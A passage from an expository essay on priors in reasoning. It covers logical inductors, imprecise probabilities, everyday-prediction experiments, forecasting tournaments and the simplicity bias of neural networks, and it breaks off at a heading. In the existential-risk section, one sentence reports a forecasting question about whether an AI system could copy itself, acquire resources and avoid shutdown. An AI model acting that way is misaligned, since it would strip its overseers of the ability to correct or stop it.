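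The traders in this market are computer programs. Each day they use the price history to decide what to buy and sell, and their running time on day n must be polynomial in n. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" that the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it, and a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

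Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. From then on, the trader gains 50 cents a day, so these prices fail the criterion.

The digits of π are harder because no trader can calculate them in time. Suppose that the market adds a claim each day that some very distant digit is a 7, and that a tenth of these claims are true but their prices stay at 15 cents. A trader can sell a share in each claim at 15 cents and will eventually pay out an average of 10 cents per share. If it limits the size of its unsettled bets, its possible losses stay bounded while its gains grow without limit. If the prices stay at 5 cents, another trader can profit in the same way by buying. The price of each day's claim must therefore approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient trader can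 pick out digits that are 7s more or less than a tenth of the time. Once a digit has been calculated, the price of its claim moves to $0 or $1.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the general idea that if the prices fail to reflect a pattern that some efficient method can find, a trader can use that method to exploit them.

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because traders react to prices and the prices have to allow for those reactions. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Any price below 50 cents is too low, and any other price is too high. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number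 of traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade.

### What logical inductors learn, and when

The probability a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, and the limiting probabilities obey the probability axioms. A logical inductor also comes to assign high probability to claims from reliable sources before it has proofs of them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start believing the next ones. If an efficient program writes out one theorem a day, the probability assigned to each theorem on its day approaches 1 as the days go on, however long the proofs are.

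Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, and this can be proved for each input but not for all inputs at once. A logical inductor becomes nearly certain of each new case, but its probability for the general law stays below 1 forever. No computable method can both approach consistent beliefs and always become certain of a general law as it goes through all of the cases.

Logical inductors can also forecast data if the language includes symbols for the bits of a sequence, with no axioms about them. The limiting probability that the sequence begins with x is then at least a fixed positive fraction of the universal prior's probability, M(x), so the limit dominates the universal prior. The universal prior does not dominate the limit. One reason is that the standard axioms of arithmetic leave some sentences undecided. A logical inductor gives a positive probability to the data being a complete,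 consistent set of answers to these sentences, while the universal prior gives this a probability of zero.

These results do not conflict with Putnam's argument, because they concern the limiting prices, which are only limit-computable.

The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Their example sets the price of every sentence to zero on day 23. By the same theorem, a program could produce nonsense for the first million days and still meet the criterion. The universal prior, by contrast, has a bound on its total loss, even though nobody can calculate it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they consider it unclear how far it solves the problem of old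 evidence.

The criterion also allows many logical inductors. They must all agree in the limit on any sentence that the axioms prove or refute. If the axioms leave a sentence undecided, its limiting probability must lie strictly between 0 and 1, but the criterion does not determine where. For such sentences, the choice of algorithm plays much the same role as the choice of a universal machine.

### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

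A physicist in 1900 could not have given general relativity a prior probability, because nobody had thought of it. She could have reserved some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the known theories is right". But a catch-all has no definite likelihood, because nobody can calculate how probable Mercury's orbit would be under a theory that hasn't been described.

In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) represent the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, it takes over part of the catch-all's probability, and the ratios between the old theories stay the same. They call this open-minded Bayesianism.

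Suppose theories A and B began with probabilities of 60 and 30 per cent, which left 10 per cent for the catch-all. The observations so far had a probability of 1 per cent under A and 0.2 per cent under B. Someone now proposes theory C, under which they had a probability of 50 per cent, and gives it 4 of the catch-all's 10 points. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.006 for A, 0.0006 for B and 0.02 for C. A is ten times as probable as B, just as it was before, but C is now more than three times as probable as A. The old evidence has supported a new theory. (The catch-all's other 6 points still have no definite likelihood, so these are only relative probabilities.)

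This generosity towards new theories can favor ones made up to fit past data. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin 20 times, and a friend proposes that those exact results were bound to happen and that every later toss will be heads. The 20 results have a probability of 1 under this theory and about one in a million under "the coin is fair". Even if the new theory's prior is only a thousandth of the fair-coin theory's, its posterior probability is about 1,000 times higher. The next tail refutes it, but the friend can then propose another theory that fits all 21 results.

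*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021), by Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide, shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method consequently loses a guarantee that ordinary Bayesian updating has. If false theories of this kind keep arriving, a forecaster may never settle on the true one, even after it is on her list. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving new theories no credit for old data. A new theory is assigned the same likelihood on past observations as the forecaster's own past predictions, so it can gain an advantage only by predicting future observations better. Under that rule, Mercury's orbit, which was already known, would not have counted in favour of Einstein's theory.

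The universal prior avoids this trade-off. A program that contains 20 arbitrary coin tosses needs roughly 20 extra bits, which lowers its prior probability enough to cancel the advantage it gets from fitting the tosses. An open-minded forecaster could do the same by giving contrived theories less of the catch-all's probability, but she would have to decide which theories are contrived, and the answer depends on the choice of universal machine.

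### Checking a model and replacing it

Working statisticians rarely use a catch-all hypothesis. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Gelman and Shalizi argue that the most successful Bayesian practice depends on checking and revising models, and that these steps fall outside the Bayesian theory of confirmation. A statistician chooses a model, updates it by Bayes' rule, then tries to show that it is wrong and changes it if she succeeds. A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) connects this approach with Karl Popper's view that scientists should subject their theories to severe tests.

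The alternating sequence that Laplace's rule fails to predict shows how a check can work. After 100 alternating bits, the model behind the rule describes the data as tosses of a roughly fair coin, and nothing in Bayes' rule signals a problem. But the statistician can simulate new sequences from the fitted model. In each simulated sequence, about half of the 99 neighbouring pairs of bits differ, and rarely more than 65 do. All 99 pairs differ in the real data, so she can reject the model without having a rival to compare it with.

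An orthodox Bayesian can reply that a wide enough prior would already have contained the replacement. The universal prior includes a short program for the alternating sequence. If that program is 20 bits longer than the one for coin tosses, the two become equally probable after 20 bits of the sequence, and the odds favor the alternating program by 2^80 to 1 after 100, without a check. On this view, the statistician has some belief in hypotheses that she left out of her model for convenience, and she uses the check to decide when to bring them back.

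The reply explains why replacing a model can be rational, but it does little to help the statistician find a replacement, because nobody can search such a prior. People also do not seem to have one, since they often cannot name any alternative until a model has failed. The orthodox side has a stronger case when it comes to choosing the replacement, because many models pass the check on neighbouring bits, including "the bits always alternate" and "the bits alternate 100 times and then stop". The check cannot rank these two, so the statistician needs something like a prior to choose between them.

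### Sets of priors

Someone might say there is a 75 per cent chance that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, but struggle to explain why it isn't 75.001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes models that replace her single prior with a set of exact priors. She updates each one by Bayes' rule, and her opinion consists of all their probabilities together.

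Many Bayesians accept that people's probabilities are vague, but attribute this to limited introspection and computing power. Defenders of sets of priors argue that even an ideal agent should often be imprecise, because its evidence may be too thin to justify an exact number. A set containing Spiegel and Turner's three priors would give probabilities ranging from 0.01 to 99.4 per cent that life has a low rate of origin, which fairly reflects how little the evidence settles.

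Sets of priors can also explain a common pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no single prior fits both. A set of priors that includes every probability of blue from 0 to 2/3 can fit them, if the person prefers bets whose odds she knows. Another explanation is that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of trying to trick them.

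The width of the set affects how quickly it can learn. The table shows the range of probabilities for a hypothesis A when each piece of evidence is ten times likelier if A is true:

| Pieces of evidence | Narrow committee | Wide committee | Committee with every value between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% to 90% | 0.0001% to 99.9999% | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 53% to 99% | 0.001% to almost 100% | 0% to 100% |
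| 4 | 99.9% to almost 100% | 1% to almost 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 99% to almost 100% | 0% to 100% |

Philosophers call the failure in the last column belief inertia. The odds of every member of that committee rise tenfold each time. But for any given odds, some member started at a tenth of those odds and has just reached them, so the set as a whole still covers the same range of odds.

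Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state from which one should not expect to learn, and recommended slightly narrower sets of priors. For example, a set can include every possible starting probability that a raven is black but limit Carnap's λ to 2, so that no starting probability counts for more than two imaginary observations. After 100 black ravens, the lowest probability that the next one is black is then 100/102, or 98 per cent. With a limit of 10 it is 100/110, or 91 per cent, and with no limit it stays at zero.

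Another remedy is to remove members whose predictions were very poor, such as those that gave the evidence less than a thousandth of the probability that the best member gave it. In the last column of the table, this rule would remove no members after three pieces of evidence. After four, it would remove every member that initially gave A a probability below about 0.09 per cent, and the rest would give A at least 90 per cent.

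Both remedies need a number that the evidence does not supply, such as the limit of two observations or the threshold of a thousandth. This is awkward for people who adopted sets so that their opinions would reflect only their evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which an agent whose set includes everything the evidence allows may never learn, but the ways to escape this seem to bring back assumptions that go beyond the evidence. Bradley, a defender of imprecise probabilities, argues that some of these models still do better than single priors when one also requires that irrelevant changes of description make no difference.

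New information can even widen a set of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Roger White gives an example with a fair coin and a claim X about which one knows nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of the coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. Before the toss, every member of the set gives heads a probability of 50 per cent. The coin lands with "X" showing, so it has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. A member that gave X a probability of 90 per cent now gives heads 90 per cent, and one that gave X 10 per cent now gives heads 10 per cent. The probabilities for heads now cover the whole range, and the same would have happened if "not X" had come up.

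Using a set of priors also makes decisions harder. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and the set includes every possible chance of heads. The first bet offered loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each bet has a positive expected value under some priors and a negative one under others, so refusing either seems permissible. But anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no decision rule for sets could rule out refusing both. He later acknowledged that some rules do, although critics have found other cases in which those rules lead to strange choices.

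### The best use of limited time

Each of these theories drops one requirement of the ideal and keeps most of the others. Resource-rational analysis starts from the reasoner's limits instead. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. The definition comes from work on bounded optimality in artificial intelligence, which looks for the best program that a given machine can run. In the simplest case, the best strategy is the one with the highest value of

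expected benefit of the answer − expected cost of the thinking

For example, suppose a perfect calculation would give "yes" a 70 per cent probability and "no" 30 per cent, and a right answer earns $1. A person can't do the calculation, but she can imagine outcomes one at a time, and "yes" comes to mind 70 per cent of the time. She answers with whichever outcome she imagined more often.

| Outcomes imagined | Chance of a right answer | Value if each costs 1 cent | Value if each costs 3 cents |
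|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 50.0 cents | 50.0 cents |
| 1 | 58% | 57.0 cents | 55.0 cents |
| 3 | 61.4% | 58.4 cents | 52.4 cents |
| 5 | 63.5% | 58.5 cents | 48.5 cents |
| 7 | 65.0% | 58.0 cents | 44.0 cents |

If each imagined outcome costs 3 cents, she should imagine just one and base her answer on it. She will then answer "no" 30 per cent of the time, which an unbounded reasoner would never do, and she may answer the same question differently on different days. She should imagine more outcomes if the stakes are higher or each one costs less. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that models of this kind can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

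The best strategy for a reasoner with limited resources need not resemble the ideal, though defenders of the universal prior as a gold standard tend to picture good reasoning as a rough copy of it. When time is short, a fixed rule of thumb that doesn't use probabilities may work better than a hurried attempt to apply Bayes' rule. *Rational use of cognitive resources* proposes finding such strategies by working out the best algorithm for a simple model of the mind's computing resources, then repeating this for increasingly realistic models.

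The method depends on an accurate description of the equipment and its costs. If researchers can adjust the costs after they see how people behave, they can make almost any mistake look optimal. In the example, imagining a single outcome is rational at a cost of 3 cents but too hasty at 1 cent, so the theory makes a real prediction only if researchers can measure the cost independently.

Resource rationality also needs a prior, although the reasoner may not have one. A strategy's expected benefit is an average over the problems she will face, and someone has to judge how common each kind of problem is. For everyday tasks, such as judging distances or guessing how long a journey will take, one can count how often a strategy succeeds, and people can drop the strategies that fail. No one can make such a count for hard-to-test questions, so a strategy that makes the best use of limited time elsewhere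 may do badly on them without anyone finding out.

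## The priors people use and the record of their judgement

People cannot write down their priors in full, so psychologists infer them from what people predict. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film will earn in total if it has earned $10 million so far. Each student made predictions about five quantities, such as lifespans or the baking times of cakes, and saw only one number for each, so any skill they showed had to come from what they already knew.

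A Bayesian answer combines a prior over the total, T, with the likelihood of the current value, t. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that every point in the course of a film or a life is equally likely to be the one at which someone comes across it, so the likelihood is 1/T for totals of at least t and zero for smaller totals. They used the posterior median as the best prediction and took most of their priors from real records, including those for 5,302 films and 1,000 poems.

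Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which the prior is proportional to T^(−γ), so most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. Multiplying by 1/T gives a posterior proportional to T^(−γ−1). The probability that the total exceeds T is then (t/T)^γ, which equals one half when

T = 2^(1/γ) × t

The film records imply a multiple of about 1.5. The same rule would be absurd for lifespans, since it predicts that a girl of 10 will die at 15 and that her grandfather of 75 will live to 112. Each kind of quantity needs its own rule:

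| Quantity | Shape of the real distribution | Best prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | Power law | Multiply by about 1.5 | $40 million so far, $60 million in total |
| Lifespans | Bell curve around 75 years | The average, or slightly more than the current age for old people | A man of 39 will live to about 75 |
| Reigns of pharaohs | A peak at short reigns, then a long tail | Add about 6.5 years | 11 years so far, 17.5 in total |

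Griffiths and Tenenbaum reported that the students' median predictions for lifespans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and the terms of US representatives were indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions. The students' predictions for cake baking times were also close, although these times follow no simple curve. If the students had used a single all-purpose prior, proportional to 1/T, they would have doubled every number they were given and expected a man of 83 to live to 166.

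The students did worse on pharaohs. They were right to add a roughly constant number of years, but they added too many. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. A prior with that median fits the students' predictions well. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that people borrowed the shape of the distribution from modern monarchs and did not shorten the reigns enough for ancient Egypt.

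Two other questions could not test the theory. More than half of the students said a marriage would last "forever", so the median answer was not usable. For time spent on hold, nobody knew the true distribution, so the researchers chose the prior that best fitted the students' answers.

### Individuals or crowds

The predictions that match the records are the medians of large groups, and a group can know more than any of its members. In 1906 Francis Galton collected visitors' guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock show. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. In a 2008 reply that shares the original paper's main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued that the students' priors might be an illusion created by pooling their predictions.

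In their model, a person remembers only two examples of a quantity. She discards any that are smaller than the number in the question and answers with the smallest that remains. If none remains, she adds 30 per cent to the number in the question. If the question is about a man of 50, someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 answers 70, and someone who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 answers 65. Neither knows much about lifespans, but the examples remembered by 200 people form a good sample of the real distribution.

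This model fitted the medians better than the Bayesian one for most of the eight quantities. It failed for a man of 96, predicting that he would live to almost 125, until Mozer and colleagues reduced the 30 per cent to 3 per cent. They concluded that individuals may have crude knowledge and simple rules of thumb, and that averaging their answers makes the group accurate.

### Drawing out a prior by iterated learning

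A technique called iterated learning can test this, because it bases each question on a person's answer to the previous one. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky trace the technique to experiments that Frederic Bartlett published in 1932. Bartlett had each participant reconstruct something from memory and gave the result to the next participant to remember. The reproductions drifted towards what the participants already expected.

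In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain conditions, such a chain converges to the learners' prior wherever it starts. Suppose that an urn holds either 90 per cent white balls (A) or 10 per cent (B), and that every learner gives A a prior probability of 80 per cent. The first learner sees one ball and picks A or B at random, with probabilities equal to their posteriors. The experimenter then draws a ball from an urn of the kind the first learner picked and shows it to the second learner, and so on. If the chain starts with a ball from urn B, the first learner picks A with a probability of 37 per cent, the fifth with 77 per cent and the tenth with 79.9 per cent. If it starts with a ball from urn A, the corresponding figures are 91, 81 and 80.0 per cent.

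The chain settles at 80 per cent because posteriors average out to the prior when the data come from hypotheses distributed according to that prior. But this requires learners to choose each urn with a probability equal to its posterior. If they always picked the more probable urn, a white ball would always lead to A and a black one to B, and the chain would settle at 50 per cent. An experimenter who didn't know which way people choose could therefore mistake a prior of 80 per cent for one of 50 per cent.

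When real people learn from one another in a chain, what the first person was taught does stop mattering. In one experiment, people learned how one quantity depends on another, as stopping distance depends on speed, and each person's answers became the next person's lessons. Some chains began with a falling line, some with a curve and some with random points, but after eight generations all had reached a rising straight line. Other researchers have used iterated learning to study miniature languages and the songs of songbirds, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*.

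In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) ran each chain within a single person to answer Mozer. They asked 35 participants about eight of the earlier quantities, with 20 questions on each. If a participant predicted that a man would live to 80, the computer picked a random age between 0 and 80 for the man in her next question on lifespans. They mixed the chains, so a question about a cake might follow one about a pharaoh.

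A person who remembers only two examples should soon get stuck in this procedure. Once she has answered with the smaller example, every later question will involve a number smaller than that example, so she will keep giving the same answer. Simulations showed that this should happen to at least 94 per cent of people within ten questions for most quantities, and to 77 per cent for film takings. But people in the experiment kept giving varied answers. By the fourth question or sooner, their answers no longer depended on where the chain had started, and for most quantities the answers were spread out much like the real distributions.

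The Bayesian model's average error in predicting that spread was 11.1, against 30.1 for the two-example model. But most of the difference came from film takings, and the two-example model did slightly better on poems and lifespans. People's distributions for films and pharaohs also had the wrong width. The experiment is good evidence that people don't rely on two fixed examples, but someone who recalled a new pair for each question wouldn't get stuck and would also give varied answers.

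### One and done

In *One and Done* (2014), Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum accept much of Mozer's point about individuals. People's answers to the same question are spread roughly as widely as the posterior itself, as if each person had drawn one possible outcome from it and reported that. If everyone had calculated the median of the same posterior, their answers would agree apart from some noise.

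The same thing happens when people learn to sort objects into two categories. The share of people who put a new object in the first category almost exactly matches the probability given by a Bayesian model that averages over every possible rule. But each person's answers to seven new objects are far more consistent with one another than averaging would produce. Each person seems to have adopted one or a few rules, with more people adopting the more probable ones.

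Sampling can make sense for a bounded reasoner, as in the earlier example of a person who paid a few cents for each outcome she imagined. Vul and colleagues consider the time sampling takes instead of money. They calculate that when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a single sample is best unless acting takes at least about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

On this account, people may have detailed priors but use very little of them at a time. This works well over many small decisions, where the errors average out, but poorly for a single important one.

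### What the choice of model hides

Marcus and Davis (2013) object that these results depend on what the researchers chose to study and how they modelled it. For example, people judge well whether a tower of blocks will fall, and one group of researchers concluded that the mind runs a noisy version of Newton's mechanics. But the same model implies that people should always predict correctly which way a balance beam will tip, and many adults get this wrong. Most people also wrongly expect a stone released from a whirling string to keep curving. Marcus and Davis list similar pairs of successes and failures in memory, word learning and social judgement, and suspect that the literature over-reports the successes.

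Their second objection is to the likelihood. The film prediction assumes that one is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings, but big films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days and $533 million in all, so hardly anyone can have heard about it when its total was $10 million. Similarly, the model for poems assumes that a friend's favourite line is equally likely to be any line, but people usually prefer the first or the last.

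The best prediction depends on this assumption. Suppose instead that the chance of hearing about a film at a given point rises in proportion to what it has earned so far. With the same prior, the exponent in the formula becomes 1/(γ + 1), and the best prediction for a film that has taken $40 million falls from $60 million to about $52 million. In that case, the students who said $60 million were either too optimistic or using a different prior, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

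Marcus and Davis therefore want independent evidence of people's priors. Iterated learning provides some, because the computer really does pick each number with equal probability between zero and the last answer, as the assumed likelihood requires. But participants who don't know this may interpret the numbers as they would outside the laboratory, and then the chain need not end at their prior. The experiments show that people know a good deal about the sizes of everyday quantities and the shapes of their distributions, but they are much weaker evidence that people combine this knowledge with new data in the best possible way.

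### Forecasting tournaments

Everyone has had feedback on familiar things like film takings and cakes. Forecasting tournaments test people on less familiar questions, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, and score them once the outcomes are known. They usually use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

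The best-known forecasting tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers under the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It gave some of them about an hour of training, which included advice to begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. The training improved their scores by roughly a tenth. The project also put the top 2 per cent of each year's forecasters, its "superforecasters", into teams of their own. Most superforecasters continued to do well the next year, which luck alone would not explain.

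A base rate is a prior that people can check against a record. They still have to decide which cases are similar, and experienced forecasters often try several classes of cases and compare the results. To estimate whether a prime minister will stay in office, a forecaster could start from the base rate for all prime ministers, for those who lead coalitions, or for those who have just lost a vote.

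The volunteers who revised their forecasts often, usually by small amounts, were more accurate, as one would expect if they treated each piece of news as weak evidence. Their accuracy may also partly reflect how much effort they put in.

Averaging people's forecasts helped as well, because independent errors partly cancel. It helps less when people have seen one another's answers, and averaging many guesses from one person is barely better than averaging two from different people. A simple average can also be too cautious. If five people start from even odds, and each has separate evidence that justifies a forecast of 70 per cent, their combined evidence justifies odds of (7/3)⁵ to 1, or 98.6 per cent. If they all have the same evidence, the right forecast is still 70 per cent. The project's statisticians therefore moved the average towards 0 or 100 per cent, by an amount they chose from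 past results.

AI systems now take part in similar tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests people and language models on events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model in its comparison. Models had already overtaken the general public, and a straight-line projection suggested they would match superforecasters in late 2026. These scores predate the models released in 2026 and do not establish a limit on what AI forecasters can do.

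### Forecasts of human extinction

None of these habits transfers easily to human extinction. Extinction has no useful base rate, because it has never happened and nobody could have recorded it if it had. Forecasters can revise their estimates, but they will not find out whether the revisions improved them. Averaging the estimates cancels independent errors but leaves any that the forecasters share.

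Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them, with prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy. The two groups' forecasts moved hardly any closer over the months of discussion. At the end, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert put it at 6 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts, so the experts' odds were about eight times as high.

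The institute designed its 2023 debate between concerned and skeptical groups to rule out the possibility that participants had simply lacked the time or motive to understand one another. The participants spent eight weeks reading, discussing each other's arguments and looking for the questions on which they really differed.

| Median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before the debate | After |
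|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate narrowed the gap between the two groups' odds from more than 300-fold to about 200-fold. By then each side could describe the other's position well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. The best one they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average. They disagreed much less over a longer period. The skeptics' median probability that AI would cause some extremely bad outcome within 1,000 years was 30 per cent, and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Part of the dispute was therefore about how soon powerful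 AI would arrive and how quickly society could adapt to it.

People who change their opinions only slightly after eight weeks of argument need not be irrational. Most of the participants already knew the main arguments, and an argument that someone has already taken into account gives her no new evidence. The institute had also chosen the debaters because they disagreed, but the participants in the 2022 tournament were not chosen that way, and their opinions moved just as little.

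In 2025 the institute scored the short-run questions from the 2022 tournament that had been resolved by then. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent to an AI system doing so by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 per cent.

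That result counts somewhat against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve. It is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone. Across the participants, the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and estimates of existential risk, so the most accurate forecasters included both optimists and pessimists on that risk.

On ordinary questions, good forecasters use many partial models, such as several base rates, an analogy and a rough causal story, and they learn from their scores which ones to keep. The participants in these studies also had many partial models for AI risk, comparing it with earlier technologies, the fate of other species and past predictions of doom. But they had no scores from which to learn how much weight each comparison deserved, so they had to rely on their general outlook, which barely changed over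 eight weeks of evidence and argument. On such questions people seem to depend on their priors almost as much as an ideal inductive agent would.

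## The priors built into neural networks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The network has a prior, even though nobody writes it down. If we choose all the parameters at random many times, the network's prior probability for a given function from inputs to outputs is the share of draws that produce that function.

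For a single neuron, one can work out this prior exactly. Suppose the neuron takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. If the three parameters w₁, w₂ and b are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the functions have these probabilities:

| What the function does | Number of functions | Total probability if all 16 were equal | Total probability with random parameters |
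|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same output | 2 | 12.5% | 55.4% |
| Copies or reverses one input | 4 | 25% | 19.2% |
| Singles out one combination, such as "both are 1" | 8 | 50% | 25.4% |
| Tests whether the inputs are equal | 2 | 12.5% | 0% |

More than half of all parameter draws give a constant output. A single neuron cannot compute whether its inputs are equal, whatever its parameters, but a network with a few more neurons can.

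### Functions of seven inputs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applied this method to a network with seven yes-or-no inputs. These have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The paper measured a function's complexity by how far a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated blocks, could shorten the string of its 128 outputs. Every function that came up often had low complexity. More probable functions also tended to be simpler by other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function.

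That result left open whether the bias was what made networks learn well. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (final version 2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues therefore altered the bias. With a suitable type of neuron, drawing a network's parameters from a wider bell curve weakens its preference for simple functions. The team varied the curve's width, σ, from 1 to 8. Their network had ten layers of 40 neurons, and they drew its parameters 100 million times.

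Even a slight weakening has a large effect, because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally probable. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this at σ = 1. If α is only 0.9, the functions of complexity 120 are together 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as those of complexity 20. At σ = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the network nearly always produced complex ones.

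The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. Exactly 2^64 functions fit any such training set perfectly. These all have a likelihood of 1 and the rest have a likelihood of 0, so in Bayesian terms only the prior can make one fitting function more probable than another. A learner that picked a fitting function at random would get half the test cases wrong on average. Across 1,000 random starting points, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

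Training adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the error; it does not literally apply Bayes' rule. To test whether the prior still explains the outcome, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit m training examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With ε at 10 per cent and 64 examples, that is roughly 1 in 850. The resulting posterior matched the main pattern in the complexity of the functions the trained networks learned.

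Similar effects appeared in networks trained on images, using 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. Networks with a weaker bias made more errors. Giving a quarter or half of the digits wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the stronger bias.

This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps ordinary networks generalize. But the researchers could not make the bias much stronger, so they did not test whether its usual strength is best. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in language models comes from biases that training introduces, which would not appear in networks with random parameters.

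### Training a network to have a chosen prior

A designer can also give a network a prior through its training data. Suppose half of the training sequences come from an urn with 90 per cent white balls and half from an urn with 10 per cent. Among the sequences that begin with a white ball, the second ball is white 82 per cent of the time. A forecast of 82 per cent therefore has the lowest average log loss, and Bayes' rule gives the same forecast. A large enough network, trained to reduce its log loss on many such sequences, will learn to make that forecast without calculating a posterior. If 80 per cent of the sequences came from the first urn, the forecast would rise to 88 per cent.

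In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced the urns with random computer programs. They ran the programs on universal machines and trained several kinds of network to predict the output, aiming to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. According to Young's summary, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did better than the other types but had trouble with sequences longer than those in training. A 2026 follow-up attributes this difficulty to how the networks encoded positions.

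The programs could run only for a limited time, so the training data came from a shortened version of the universal prior. The trained network is also computable, so by Putnam's argument it will fail to predict some computable sequence. The experiment did show that a network can learn useful strategies from program output alone.

Later work has used similar data mainly to prepare networks for other tasks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that training on rich random data, generated before the task is known, helps with whatever task comes later. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses a very small programming language in which every string of instructions is a valid program. Programs can also read random bits, so they can represent sources that involve chance.

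*PRECOCIAL* (2026) searches for a Python program that generates good training data. The search starts from a handwritten program that combines earlier ideas, including nested brackets, sorting, arithmetic and cellular automata like the Game of Life. A check rejects any program whose output contains English words. These designs depend on human choices about which patterns are worth training on, so they are already some way from a prior defined by a universal machine alone.

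### Deliberately narrow priors

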